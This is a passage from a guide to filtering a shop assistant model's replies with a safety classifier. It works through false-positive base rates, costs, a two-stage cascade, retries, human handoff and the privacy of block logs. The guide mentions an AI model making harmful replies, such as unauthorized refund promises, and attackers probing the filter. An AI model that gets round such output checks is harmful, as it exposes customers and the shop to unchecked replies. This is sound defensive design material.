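The server could wait a few seconds after a long message and join it to any that follow. This works well for WhatsApp, where people often send several short messages in a row, but the joined text would need a higher cap. A lamp shop might sensibly let the assistant read up to 1,000 characters and send anything between 1,000 and 5,000 to a person. Long complaints would then reach staff, who can probably handle them better than the assistant.

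### How often a block is a mistake

When harmful replies are rare, most of the replies a classifier blocks can be harmless, even if it judges almost every reply correctly. Suppose an assistant writes a million replies, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It blocks 900 harmful replies and 4,995 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its blocks are correct.

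If p is the share of replies that are harmful, c is the share of harmful replies that the classifier catches and f is its false-positive rate, then the share of blocks that are correct is:

cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

The table keeps p at 0.1% and c at 90%, and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Harmful replies blocked | Harmless replies blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
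|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 0.5% | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.05% | 900 | About 500 | 64% |
| 0.005% | 900 | About 50 | 95% |

Catching every harmful reply at the same false-positive rate would only raise the share from 15% to 17%. When harm is rare, the false-positive rate affects honest customers far more than the catch rate does, though the catch rate still determines how much harm gets through.

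The false-positive rate per reply also understates the share of customers who notice a wrong block. If mistakes are independent, a rate of 0.5% gives a harmless ten-reply conversation about a 5% chance of at least one wrong block. In practice, the mistakes would probably cluster among customers who ask about sensitive subjects such as refunds or electrical safety.

If 15% of a classifier's blocks are correct, it makes about 5.6 wrong blocks for every correct one. It is still worthwhile if a harmful reply costs more than 5.6 times as much as a wrong block. Suppose each wrong block takes up six minutes of an employee's time, which costs the shop $2. The wrong blocks then cost about $11 for every harmful reply stopped, which is well worth it to prevent an $80 refund promise but may not be to prevent a slightly rude phrase.

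Staff time can also cost much more than the classifier. If the lamp shop's assistant wrote 10,000 replies a month, the same rates would give nine correct blocks and about 50 wrong ones. At $2 each, the wrong blocks would cost about $100 in staff time, while both AWS checks on all 10,000 replies would cost about $10. Switching to a cheaper classifier with twice the false-positive rate would save the shop at most about $10 and add about $100 in staff time.

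A cascade like Anthropic's can prevent many of the mistaken blocks. The second classifier would check only the 5,895 flagged replies out of the million. If it cleared 90% of the harmless replies and blocked 95% of the harmful ones, the system would block 855 harmful replies and about 500 harmless ones. The share of correct blocks would rise to 63%, but 45 more harmful replies would reach customers.

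### What to do after a block

The customer should get a neutral reply that doesn't accuse them. Most blocks in the example above were mistakes, and even when the blocked reply was harmful, the customer may have asked an innocent question. "Sorry, I can't answer that here. Would you like to speak to someone?" works in nearly every case. It is better not to reveal the classifier's score or the rule, because an attacker could use them to adjust the next attempt.

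The server can also prompt the model again with an instruction such as "Explain the returns policy without offering a refund." This often makes sense when the first reply was useful except for one bad sentence. On the tenth turn, a second attempt would cost up to 1.8 cents with GPT-5.6 Terra and would roughly double the wait. In a streamed chat, the customer may also see one answer replaced by another.

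One retry is usually enough. If the model kept writing harmful replies and the classifier had a 10% chance of missing each one, at least one of five attempts would get through about 41% of the time. The server should check the second reply as strictly as the first.

If the second attempt fails, a person should take over. The employee needs to see the conversation so that the customer doesn't have to explain the problem again. The employee also needs to see the blocked reply, clearly marked as unsent. If nobody is available until the morning, the message to the customer should say so. A customer asking about an overheating lamp can't wait that long, so the shop should prepare a short safety message for such cases, for example telling the customer to unplug the lamp.

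The server should log each block with the reply, the rule that triggered it, the score and what the customer saw instead. By reviewing even 50 blocks a month, the owner can find out whether one rule causes most of the mistakes. The owner can't use this log to count the harmful replies the classifier missed, because it only records blocks. In the example, about one in 10,000 of the replies that passed was harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 of them would probably contain none. The owner would learn more by reviewing customer complaints, replies that mention money and replies that scored just below the threshold.

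Logs of blocked conversations reduce customers' privacy. A blocked conversation can contain a customer's address, an account of an injury or an angry message that they later regret, and if the block was a mistake, an employee reads it for no good reason. Sending every reply to an outside classifier also gives another company access to the text, so the owner should check how long that company keeps it.

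The shop can reduce the risk by removing card numbers and addresses before it stores a conversation, letting only one or two people read the log, and deleting entries after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. It may need to keep a conversation about a disputed refund for longer, but it can store that with the customer's order and delete the rest.
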